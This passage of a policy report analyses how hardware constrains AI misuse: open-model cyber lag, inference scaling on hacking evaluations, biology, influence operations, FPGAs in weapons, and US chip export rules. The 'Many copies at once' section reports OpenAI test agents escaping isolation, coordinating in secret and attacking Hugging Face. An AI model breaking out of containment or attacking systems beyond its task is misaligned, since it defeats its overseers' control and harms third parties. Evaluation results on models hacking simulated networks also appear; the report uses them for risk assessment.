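| Training a small add-on with 10 million tokens | Slightly more than for running | About one server | 2 to 12 |
| Adjusting all the parameters with 10 million tokens | 10.7 TB | 134 or more | 2 to 12 |
| Training the model from scratch | 10.7 TB | 134 or more (DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s) | 2.7 million |

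Adapting a model this way therefore takes about as many chip-hours as running it for a while, and 100,000 to a million times fewer than creating it. On a small server, training a model on a text can take less chip time than generating a text of the same length, because training keeps the arithmetic units busy.

Memory makes the larger difference. Adjusting every parameter needs about 27 times as much memory as running the model, but only briefly, so someone without a large cluster could rent one for a few hours. Methods that keep the original parameters fixed and train a small add-on avoid most of this extra memory. A limit on total operations low enough to cover any of these adaptations would also cover a great deal of ordinary use.

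Teaching a model difficult new skills by trial and error takes more computing. DeepSeek used 124,000 GPU-hours for all of V3's training after the main run, at least ten thousand times as many as in the example above.

### Cheaper answers, scarcer machines

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast for people who use a paid service. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Later research by Epoch AI, summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, finds that AI prices are dropping faster than those of any other transformative technology in history.

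These gains come from better models, better hardware and competition between providers. A private attacker gets the better models for free but still needs a machine with enough memory to run them. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 400 GB at 4 bits per weight, which has usually meant a server with eight H100s that costs about $350,000.

Skymizer's HTX-301, the chip with ordinary memory, would be much cheaper. Yuan and Long put a single card with 512 GB at about $19,000 and a server with four smaller cards at $28,000. The card would write about 16 tokens a second for one user, slightly fewer than the server. These figures are best read as what Skymizer hopes to offer, because the paper argues for the product, took its component prices from Skymizer's managers, and based its speeds on ratings and calculations.

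The card would be slow for agents that read a lot. At its rated 29 trillion operations a second, it would take about 80 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt with DeepSeek-R1. Eight H100s at their rated speed could do this in about a third of a second. Yuan and Long suggest using a GPU for reading and the cards for writing, which would raise the price.

Ordinary memory is also in short supply, which weakens their claim that the design needs nothing the AI boom has made scarce. At their price of $20 per GB, the card's 512 GB of DDR5 accounts for about $10,000 of its $18,000 in parts. If memory prices doubled, the parts would cost about $28,000.

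The shortage has already limited which machines consumers can buy. In March 2025 Apple offered the Mac Studio, a desktop computer, with up to 512 GB of memory, which is enough to run DeepSeek-R1. During 2026 it withdrew the 128, 256 and 512 GB versions, according to Yuan and Long, and the largest now has 96 GB. This mostly affects people who don't already own one of the larger versions, since those already sold still work.

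Open models have also grown larger. One H100 server could hold DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, but Kimi K3.1 Pro needs three servers, or about $1 million of hardware. Although the hardware for the best open model now costs more, a given level of ability is getting cheaper to run because smaller models keep improving. An estimate for a particular attack should therefore use the smallest model with the ability that attack requires.

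### How soon open models catch up in cybersecurity

An attacker who relies on open-weight models also has to wait for them to catch up with closed models. Barry and a colleague measured this delay with Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. They looked for the date when closed models reached about the same score as the best open model.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in October, by which time the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the lag could easily be off by a month or two.

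AISI's July study found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts this second result less because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

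Epoch AI's and AISI's estimates of the lag differ slightly because they count it differently. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch AI counted up to October. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after the closed models with similar scores, a lag within AISI's range. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

Later results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's parameters in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

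### How soon the same ability reaches a gaming computer

AI capabilities take longer to reach hardware that ordinary people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on one top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, just above the 52 that OpenAI's o1 scored at its release in December 2024.

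This was the newest estimate of its kind on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in late 2026. It relied on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, one overall index and a ranking based on users' preferences, none of which required a model to carry out an attack. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The lag is longer still for long attacks, because a gaming GPU has little memory left for caches. Six to twelve months is therefore a reasonable guess for the lag in answering questions, but probably too short for autonomous hacking.

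These delays matter because defenders can use them. When Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to develop sophisticated exploits without help, it gave early access only to trusted defenders. Uren (2026) argued on the legal site Lawfare that progress in open-weight models made the debate over Mythos moot. Fasano and colleagues reply in effect that the head start was worth having, since the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became public.

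Anthropic is defending its own decision there, but even a few months can help if software makers use them to fix the flaws. A fix protects people only once it reaches their computers, though. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 of computing, could attack Firefox users after a fix was published but before it reached them. Software makers that publish a fix well before delivering it therefore lose part of the head start.

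## Estimating how harm grows with more hardware

An attacker who already has enough hardware to run a capable model can use additional chips to generate more tokens on each attempt, which sometimes lets the model finish a task it would otherwise fail, or to run more copies and make more attempts at once. How much harm either use adds depends on the kind of attack, because some attackers lack things that chips can't supply.

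### Longer attempts or more attempts

For attempts that don't affect one another:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance that each attempt succeeds

A fixed amount of hardware can run fewer attempts at a task if each attempt is longer. AISI and the security company Irregular let models work on hacking tasks for much longer than usual to measure how the extra length affected their success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

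As an example, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. These numbers are hypothetical, but they are useful for working through the choice. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds 5.4 points. An attacker with 100 million tokens to spend could divide them in these ways:

| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Attempts | Expected successes |
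|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 50 million | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |

Short attempts produce the most successes. Doubling the length of each attempt halves the number of attempts, so it produces more successes only if each attempt's chance of success more than doubles. Here that happens only while the chance is below about 5%.

The table treats all targets as equally difficult. A 5% success rate could also mean that one target in twenty is easy and the other nineteen are too hard for short attempts, however often they are repeated. AISI's results were at least partly like this, since the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

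The best use of extra hardware depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal group that extorts money from whichever companies it can break into gains most from running more copies of a model. A spy agency that wants to get into one particular network may need to run long attempts, and to use a better model if those fail.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. At the largest token budgets, the ten short attempts did better on all five benchmarks. Scores rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, where the model carries out tasks through a computer's command line. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens up.

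None of the five benchmarks tested hacking. On TerminalBench, the most similar of them, ten attempts did better than a single attempt only at a total of 5 to 10 million tokens, which suggests that each attempt needs many tokens before extra attempts help.

Cost rarely forces an attacker with only a few targets to choose. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The choice matters more to someone who attacks thousands of networks.

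### How far longer attempts help hackers

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the gain as a change in the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI reported in May that the longest task in its collection of these tasks takes 12 hours.

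With 20 times the tokens, the models could therefore complete tasks about seven times as long. AISI also looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, and found that the tokens needed grow at most in proportion to the time the task takes a human. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If tokens were the only limit, 20 times as many should have made tasks at least 20 times as long possible, so the models must also have been getting stuck on problems that more tokens didn't solve.

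Extra tokens help most when a model has some ability at a task but isn't yet good at it. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and found that all ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack from the previous section, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped making progress early on, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had leveled off close to the end of the attack.

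A better model can matter more than any amount of extra computing, because if a model's chance of success is close to zero, a thousand copies of it are not much more dangerous than one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no route that its designers had deliberately left open. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed attempt, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

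*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At the rental price of $2.60 per GPU-hour used earlier, $50 pays for 19 GPU-hours, or between three and four H100s for the length of the attack. OpenAI's real hardware and costs are surely different, but the order of magnitude shows how little computing each attack takes once a good enough model exists.

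The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An attacker also can't just buy chips and run these models, because OpenAI hasn't published their parameters.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94%. But it scored only 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A patient attacker on a well-run network is therefore more likely to be limited by the target's defenses than by chips.

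### Many copies at once

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human attacker directed them, but the incident gives a sense of what a large group of agents looks like. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied it for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

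This is a small group by data center standards. In the earlier estimate, one server with eight H100s had room for 125 copies of Kimi K2.6, so 1,200 copies would need ten servers. Renting those 80 chips would cost about $5,000 a day. OpenAI's agents probably needed more chips, since its models may be larger and the agents' texts were very long. A large criminal group could easily afford even several times as many.

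The simple formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't describe these agents well. They shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. But copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, and the main coordinating agent reported too many duplicate efforts. Nobody repeated the attack with 100 agents or 10,000, so we can't tell from the incident how the damage grows with the number of copies.

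Reports of real attacks fit the view that AI mainly makes attacks faster and more numerous. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that there was no sign yet of a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and they exploited only familiar weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals.

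Epoch AI's polls of US adults, by contrast, have found no detectable rise in cyber incidents. Both findings can be true because some attackers who now use AI would otherwise have attacked with older tools, so AI-assisted attacks can rise faster than total attacks.

Polls can also miss a real increase. Suppose 10% of 1,000 people report an incident in one poll and 12% of another 1,000 do so in the next. That would be a fifth more victims, but the difference could be due to chance. Many attacks also hit companies and public bodies rather than individuals, and people may not learn for months that someone has stolen their data from a firm they use. The polls are good evidence against a sudden, very large wave of attacks on ordinary Americans, but weak evidence about anything smaller.

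### Biology

Some of the most useful AI models in biology took little computing to train. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Even at full rated speed, that hardware would have performed fewer than 10²² operations in that time.

Newer models are larger. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report the training compute of ESM3, a model of proteins. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give the size of their DNA model and the amount of data, so the six-times rule gives an estimate:

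| Model | Subject | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | Less than 10²² FLOP |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A thousand H100s at 35% utilization could repeat Evo 2's training in about 74 days. That would cost around $4.6 million at the same rental price, which is too much for most small groups but not for a company or a state. Many users wouldn't need to repeat the training, since Evo 2's developers published its parameters. Because of the risk of misuse, they had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. A biological model's abilities therefore depend on its data as well as its compute, and comparing its FLOP with a chatbot's is a poor way to judge which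 is more dangerous.

More chips would let someone generate more designs or ask a general model for longer advice. But nobody knows whether a design works until somebody makes and tests it, which takes equipment, materials, skilled people and time. If a research project needs 10 days of computing and 200 days in the laboratory, unlimited chips would shorten it by less than 5%.

The hacking results support the same conclusion. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program it has written. A model can't check a laboratory procedure this way without a laboratory. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations in which the model has no tools, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. This result is only suggestive, because giving medical advice is different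 from doing laboratory biology.

General models could still reduce the skill a person needs. AISI compares them with PhD-level experts at writing biology and chemistry protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Good instructions help a beginner, but following them takes practice, so a high score for writing them doesn't show how much a beginner would achieve. For now, a lack of laboratory skill or materials probably limits harm more than a lack of chips. Robotic laboratories could change that by letting models run their own experiments, which would make chips matter more.

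### Influence operations

Propaganda needs very little computing. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

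If each article took 1,500 tokens, the articles would total 150,000 tokens. The laptop in the previous section, writing 15 tokens a second, could produce them in under three hours. An eight-H100 server would take about nine hours to write a million comments of 50 tokens each. The operators used ChatGPT, so they didn't need even that much hardware of their own.

The campaigns' reach depended on things other than the volume of text. The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention, and a thousand times as many might have drawn no more. The articles needed editors willing to publish them. The Russian operators set up a false research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied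 them.

The campaign that drew official denials put its effort into people and a believable source. These are only the campaigns OpenAI caught on its own service, and better-hidden ones may work differently. Holding personal conversations with millions of people would also take far more computing than writing articles, so hardware could become a limit on campaigns if such conversations persuade people well.

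### FPGAs in weapons

The use of programmable logic in weapons is the strongest case for treating it as a source of harm. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* (2025) lists FPGAs in the guidance and control systems of the Javelin anti-tank missile and the F-35 fighter, and in radar, electronic warfare and secure communications.

Most of this is signal processing, which means using fixed mathematical rules to extract useful information from a stream of measurements. A radar receiver, for example, turns radio waves into numbers. The FPGA filters out noise, compares the result with the pulse the radar sent to find how far away an object is, and measures the shift in frequency to find its speed. Ordinary control software can then calculate how to steer.

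Filtering the signals from 16 antennas takes little arithmetic. If each signal is measured 100 million times a second and each measurement needs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, the total is about 0.2 trillion operations a second, or around one five-thousandth of an H100's rated speed. The work suits an FPGA because measurements arrive continuously and each result has to be ready within a fixed, very short time.

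How quickly a computer must respond depends on the job. A missile flying at 1,000 meters a second covers 10 meters in the 10 milliseconds that a slower computer might take to respond, but only a millimeter in a microsecond, so steering seldom requires microsecond responses. Radar and jamming often do, because a radio wave travels 300 meters in a microsecond, so even a tiny timing error gives the wrong position for an object.

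None of this requires AI. The Javelin entered service in 1996, long before today's neural networks, and the Atlantic Council treats military equipment and AI data centers as separate uses of FPGAs. Counting every weapon that contains an FPGA as an example of AI harm would greatly overstate how much FPGAs matter to AI.

Drones and missiles use AI when they have to recognize a target in a camera image. A small neural network can do this, and it can run on an FPGA or a small GPU. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* (2023) that the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, contained both an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small GPU computer sold for AI, and a Xilinx Zynq, which combines an FPGA with an ordinary processor.

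An inspection like this identifies the chips but rarely shows what they were doing. Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off and reload it from a separate memory, which the maker can encrypt. The Lancet's FPGA may have run a neural network, handled radio signals, or done both. Since the drone also carried a GPU module made for AI, its FPGA is weak evidence that AI weapons depend on programmable logic.

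FPGAs could still limit how many weapons a country can build. They suit products, including many weapons, that need more speed than a general-purpose chip offers but sell too few units to justify designing an ASIC. Replacing an FPGA can mean redesigning and retesting the electronics around it. The Atlantic Council cites a 2018 order in which the US Navy, to keep F-35s and other aircraft flying, bought FPGAs that were going out of production.

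But FPGAs are not usually in short supply. Manufacturers make most of them with older 16- to 28-nanometer processes, often for decades, and several Chinese companies now sell their own. Once a missile has the FPGA it needs, a second FPGA doesn't make it more destructive, and a missile factory is as likely to run out of motors, explosives or sensors as FPGAs. So FPGAs matter a great deal to weapons, but there is little evidence that their supply limits how much harm AI can do. The most likely exception is a small neural network that has to react within microseconds, because a GPU is too slow for that, as the particle-physics examples showed.

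### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can buy the same chips and run the same models as attackers, so more hardware doesn't necessarily increase harm. Defenders have an important advantage in cybersecurity, because a software maker that finds a flaw can fix it for all its users, while an attacker has to break into networks one by one. Software makers are also fixing more flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had fixed over a thousand in a month.

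The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that a failed attack costs an attacker a few dollars, while a faulty automatic repair can shut down a hospital or a bank. Someone also has to test and install each fix, which more chips do little to speed up in an organization with old equipment and few staff. Extra hardware therefore probably helps large software makers at least as much as it helps attackers, but small organizations that install fixes late could end up worse off.

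The same reply applies to weapons, because air-defense radars and the missiles that shoot down drones also need fast signal processing. In biology, AI can speed up vaccine design, but trials and manufacturing take much longer than the computing.

| Harm | Longer attempts | More copies | Likely binding constraint | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking many poorly defended networks | Help until the model succeeds fairly often | Help a lot | Number of copies, once the attacker has a capable model | Moderate: good tests, but few measurements of real attacks |
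| Hacking one well-defended network | Help if the model is nearly good enough | Help less, unless the copies cooperate | The model's ability and the target's defenses | Moderate: consistent tests, mostly without active defenders |
| Biological harm | Help little without a way to test results | Help little | Laboratory skill, materials and time | Weak: mostly indirect |
| Influence operations | Help little | Help little | Attention, trust and access to publishers | Moderate: real cases, but only those OpenAI caught |
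| Guided weapons and electronic warfare without AI | Not applicable | Not applicable | FPGAs during a shortage, otherwise other parts | Strong that weapons use FPGAs, weak that FPGAs limit their number |
| Weapons that recognize targets with AI | Delay usually rules them out | One small chip per weapon | A suitable small chip, either a GPU or an FPGA | Weak: inspections seldom show what the chip did |

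## Choosing which resource to restrict or monitor

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI program or prevent misuse needs a resource that matters and that it can control. Better methods matter about as much as more arithmetic, but no government can take back a method once someone publishes it.

### What makes a resource controllable

Sastry and colleagues compare computing hardware with data, algorithms and skilled people using four tests:

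- **Detectable:** Can outsiders find it? A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide, though finding the building doesn't reveal which models run inside it.
- **Excludable:** Can someone keep others from using it? Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. By contrast, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.
- **Quantifiable:** Can a regulator measure it? Inspectors can count chips, and makers publish their speed and memory.
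- **Made by few suppliers:** How many companies would have to cooperate?

They rate hardware high on all four tests. They rate a trained model low on detection and measurement, because thieves can steal it and a copy can run on little hardware. They therefore argue that governments need to regulate the development of AI as well as its use.

The last two tests are whether the target can use something else instead and how much a restriction would hurt ordinary users. The table rates the hardware in this report on all six tests, and the ratings are rough judgments.

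| Resource | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers | Hard to replace | Harm to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Large clusters yes, single servers no | High at first sale, lower after resale | High | Yes: TSMC makes nearly all | Partly: more of a weaker chip can help | Low, except for gaming chips |
| HBM | Loose stacks are easy to hide | High at first sale | High | Yes: mainly three makers | Yes: ordinary memory is much slower | Low: AI chips use most of it |
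| Advanced packaging | High: factories can't move | High: the factory can refuse an order | Medium | Yes: mainly TSMC | Partly | Low |
| Chipmaking equipment | High: machines are large and need servicing | High | Medium | Yes: only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines | Yes for those, less for older machines | High if rules cover older machines |
| FPGAs | Low: they sit inside other products | Low: resellers hold many | Low: much depends on the circuit | For the largest ones only | No for most AI, yes in an existing weapon | High: much industrial equipment needs them |

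High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better candidate for restriction or monitoring than people might expect from how little public debate it gets. Its main weakness is that the stacks are small, so buyers can stockpile or smuggle them. Controls on chipmaking equipment last longer but act slowly, because a factory that loses access to new machines can keep using the ones it has.

Packaging is most useful as a checkpoint. After TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei, the US government published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) in the Federal Register. It requires foundries to presume that a chip made with a 16-nanometer or more advanced process is restricted. One way to overcome the presumption is for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Misstating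 the transistor count to the company that packages the chip is much harder than lying about what the chip is for.

### What US chip rules have measured

Since 2022, the United States has changed what it measures several times, usually after a chip designer found a way to comply with the letter of the rules and still sell a powerful chip:

| Date | What the US measured | Threshold | What companies did |
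|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and links together | 4,800 (trillions of operations a second × bits) and 600 GB/s | Nvidia slowed the links |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic, alone or with its density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Nvidia cut the arithmetic and kept fast memory |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of HBM stacks | More than 2 GB/s per square millimeter | Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM in advance |
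| April 2025 | Memory and link bandwidth of finished chips | The H20's levels, with no number in the regulations | Nvidia designed a chip with slower memory |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory bandwidth, as ceilings for a more lenient review | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s | Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify |

#### Links between chips (2022)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was arithmetic speed equivalent to at least 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion at 16 bits, just above this threshold. The second was a total data rate of at least 600 GB/s to and from other chips, explicitly excluding traffic to working memory.

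Including link speed in the rule was reasonable, since training a large model depends on fast links. But the rule restricted only chips that met both the arithmetic and link speed thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links alone. It cut them to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, kept the H100's full arithmetic speed, more than three times the threshold.

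#### Performance density (2023)

A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition on links, explaining that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" training capability. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a license. TPP is essentially the 2022 measure of speed multiplied by bits. An H100 scores 15,832 at either 16 or 8 bits.

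With a TPP threshold alone, a designer could have gotten around the rule by cutting an H100 into four chips with a TPP of 3,958 each, and a customer could have bought four times as many. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters. An H100's die is 814 square millimeters, so its density is 19.4, and each quarter-size chip would have the same density. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 also needs a license.

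The density test makes it expensive to avoid the restriction by splitting up a chip, but doesn't rule it out. Cutting the H100 into ten would still work in principle, because each piece would have a TPP of 1,583. But the customer would need ten packages with separate memory, and far more data would have to travel between them.

The rule also created a lower tier of data-center chips that exporters could send to China after giving the government 25 days to object. This tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Ordinary customers there got a worse card, although most had no interest in training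 large models.

#### A chip under the arithmetic limit that is excellent at decode

Nvidia's main response for data centers was the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit, so it fell outside even the lower tier. But neither test measures memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

The table compares the chips on the tasks from earlier sections. It assumes rated speeds, and Llama 3 70B is stored at 8 bits per parameter:

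| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Training Llama 3 8B on one chip | 154 years | 23 years | 23 years |
| Reading a 4,000-token prompt with Llama 3 70B | 1.9 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Writing for one user | 56 tokens a second | 47 tokens a second | 67 tokens a second |
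| Writing for as many 4,000-token conversations as fit | 800 tokens a second (19 users) | 296 tokens a second (7 users) | 1,840 tokens a second (54 users) |

The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed, but it generates text 19% faster for a single user and produces 2.7 times as many tokens when its memory is full. Under an export limit on arithmetic alone, it would count as a weak chip.

How much the H20's weak arithmetic matters depends on the work. If 19 users each send a new 4,000-token prompt and want a 1,000-token answer, the H20 takes about 36 seconds of arithmetic to read the prompts and 24 seconds to write the answers, so its arithmetic is the limit. With 500-token prompts and 3,500-token answers, reading takes under 5 seconds and writing takes over a minute. Short prompts with long answers are typical of reasoning models and of the attempts a model generates in reinforcement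 learning, so the H20 could also help with part of training.

#### High-bandwidth memory (December 2024)

In December 2024, the bureau began to control HBM itself. A stack needs a license if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production was above this level. For example, an HBM3 stack with 819 GB/s and an area of about 121 square millimeters has a ratio of 6.8. A license exception allows some sales of stacks with a ratio below 3.3, under conditions meant to keep them out of Chinese AI chips.

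The control doesn't apply to HBM that is already attached to a processor, because the finished product falls under the chip rules. The H20 was still legal, so it remained a way to get HBM into China. A million H20s would contain 96 million GB, the same amount as 6 million of the 16 GB stacks that Chinese companies had been stockpiling. Huawei couldn't easily reuse that memory in its own chips, but Chinese companies could run models on the H20s.

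#### The H20 decisions (2025)

According to an Nvidia securities filing, the government told the company on April 9, 2025 that the H20 would need a license. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government sent Nvidia the requirement by letter, and the published regulations contained no numerical limit. Reuters reported in August that Nvidia had designed a new chip for China with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth, just under a limit that Reuters's sources put at 1.4 TB/s.

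Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and orders. In July it said the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August the government agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. The reversal had little to do with measurement, since officials had correctly identified the H20's strength at decode in April and that strength had not changed by August.

#### The H200 terms (2026)

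The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials review applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s for the H200, and 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s for AMD's MI325X. The Bureau seems to have set the thresholds to include these two chips, which the rule gives as its examples.

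The definition of bandwidth closes some loopholes by including ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM. It also includes any DRAM the chip reaches by another route, unless that traffic already counts toward the chip's link bandwidth. Applicants must also report link bandwidth and memory capacity, but the rule limits neither. An independent US laboratory must confirm the specifications by testing samples from each shipment.

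Capping a product's sales to China at half its US sales may do more than these ceilings to discourage chips like the H20. A chip designed only for China has no US sales, so its allowance is zero. The cap also favors companies with large US sales. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* describes the rule as a narrow route for specific products, with heavy compliance requirements, and predicts that smaller manufacturers will suffer.

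Critics of the decision tend to compare the H200 with the H20 by arithmetic. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times as powerful, which is about right for training and for processing prompts. When generating text for a single user, the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast. So the change from the H20 to the H200 mattered much more for China's ability to train models than for its ability to run them.

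#### The law in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds still determine which processors need a license, and the 2024 threshold does the same for HBM. The January 2026 rule changed how officials review license applications, but not which chips need a license. Permission to apply doesn't guarantee any trade, as Nvidia's lack of sales in China shows.

For most of this period, export controls had a gap for rented chips. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* warned data centers about training models for Chinese companies, but it required a license only if the parties knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November 2026 rule on remote access replaced this test of the customer's purpose with a test of how much computing power the customer gets, which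 is easier to check.

### How the rules treat FPGAs

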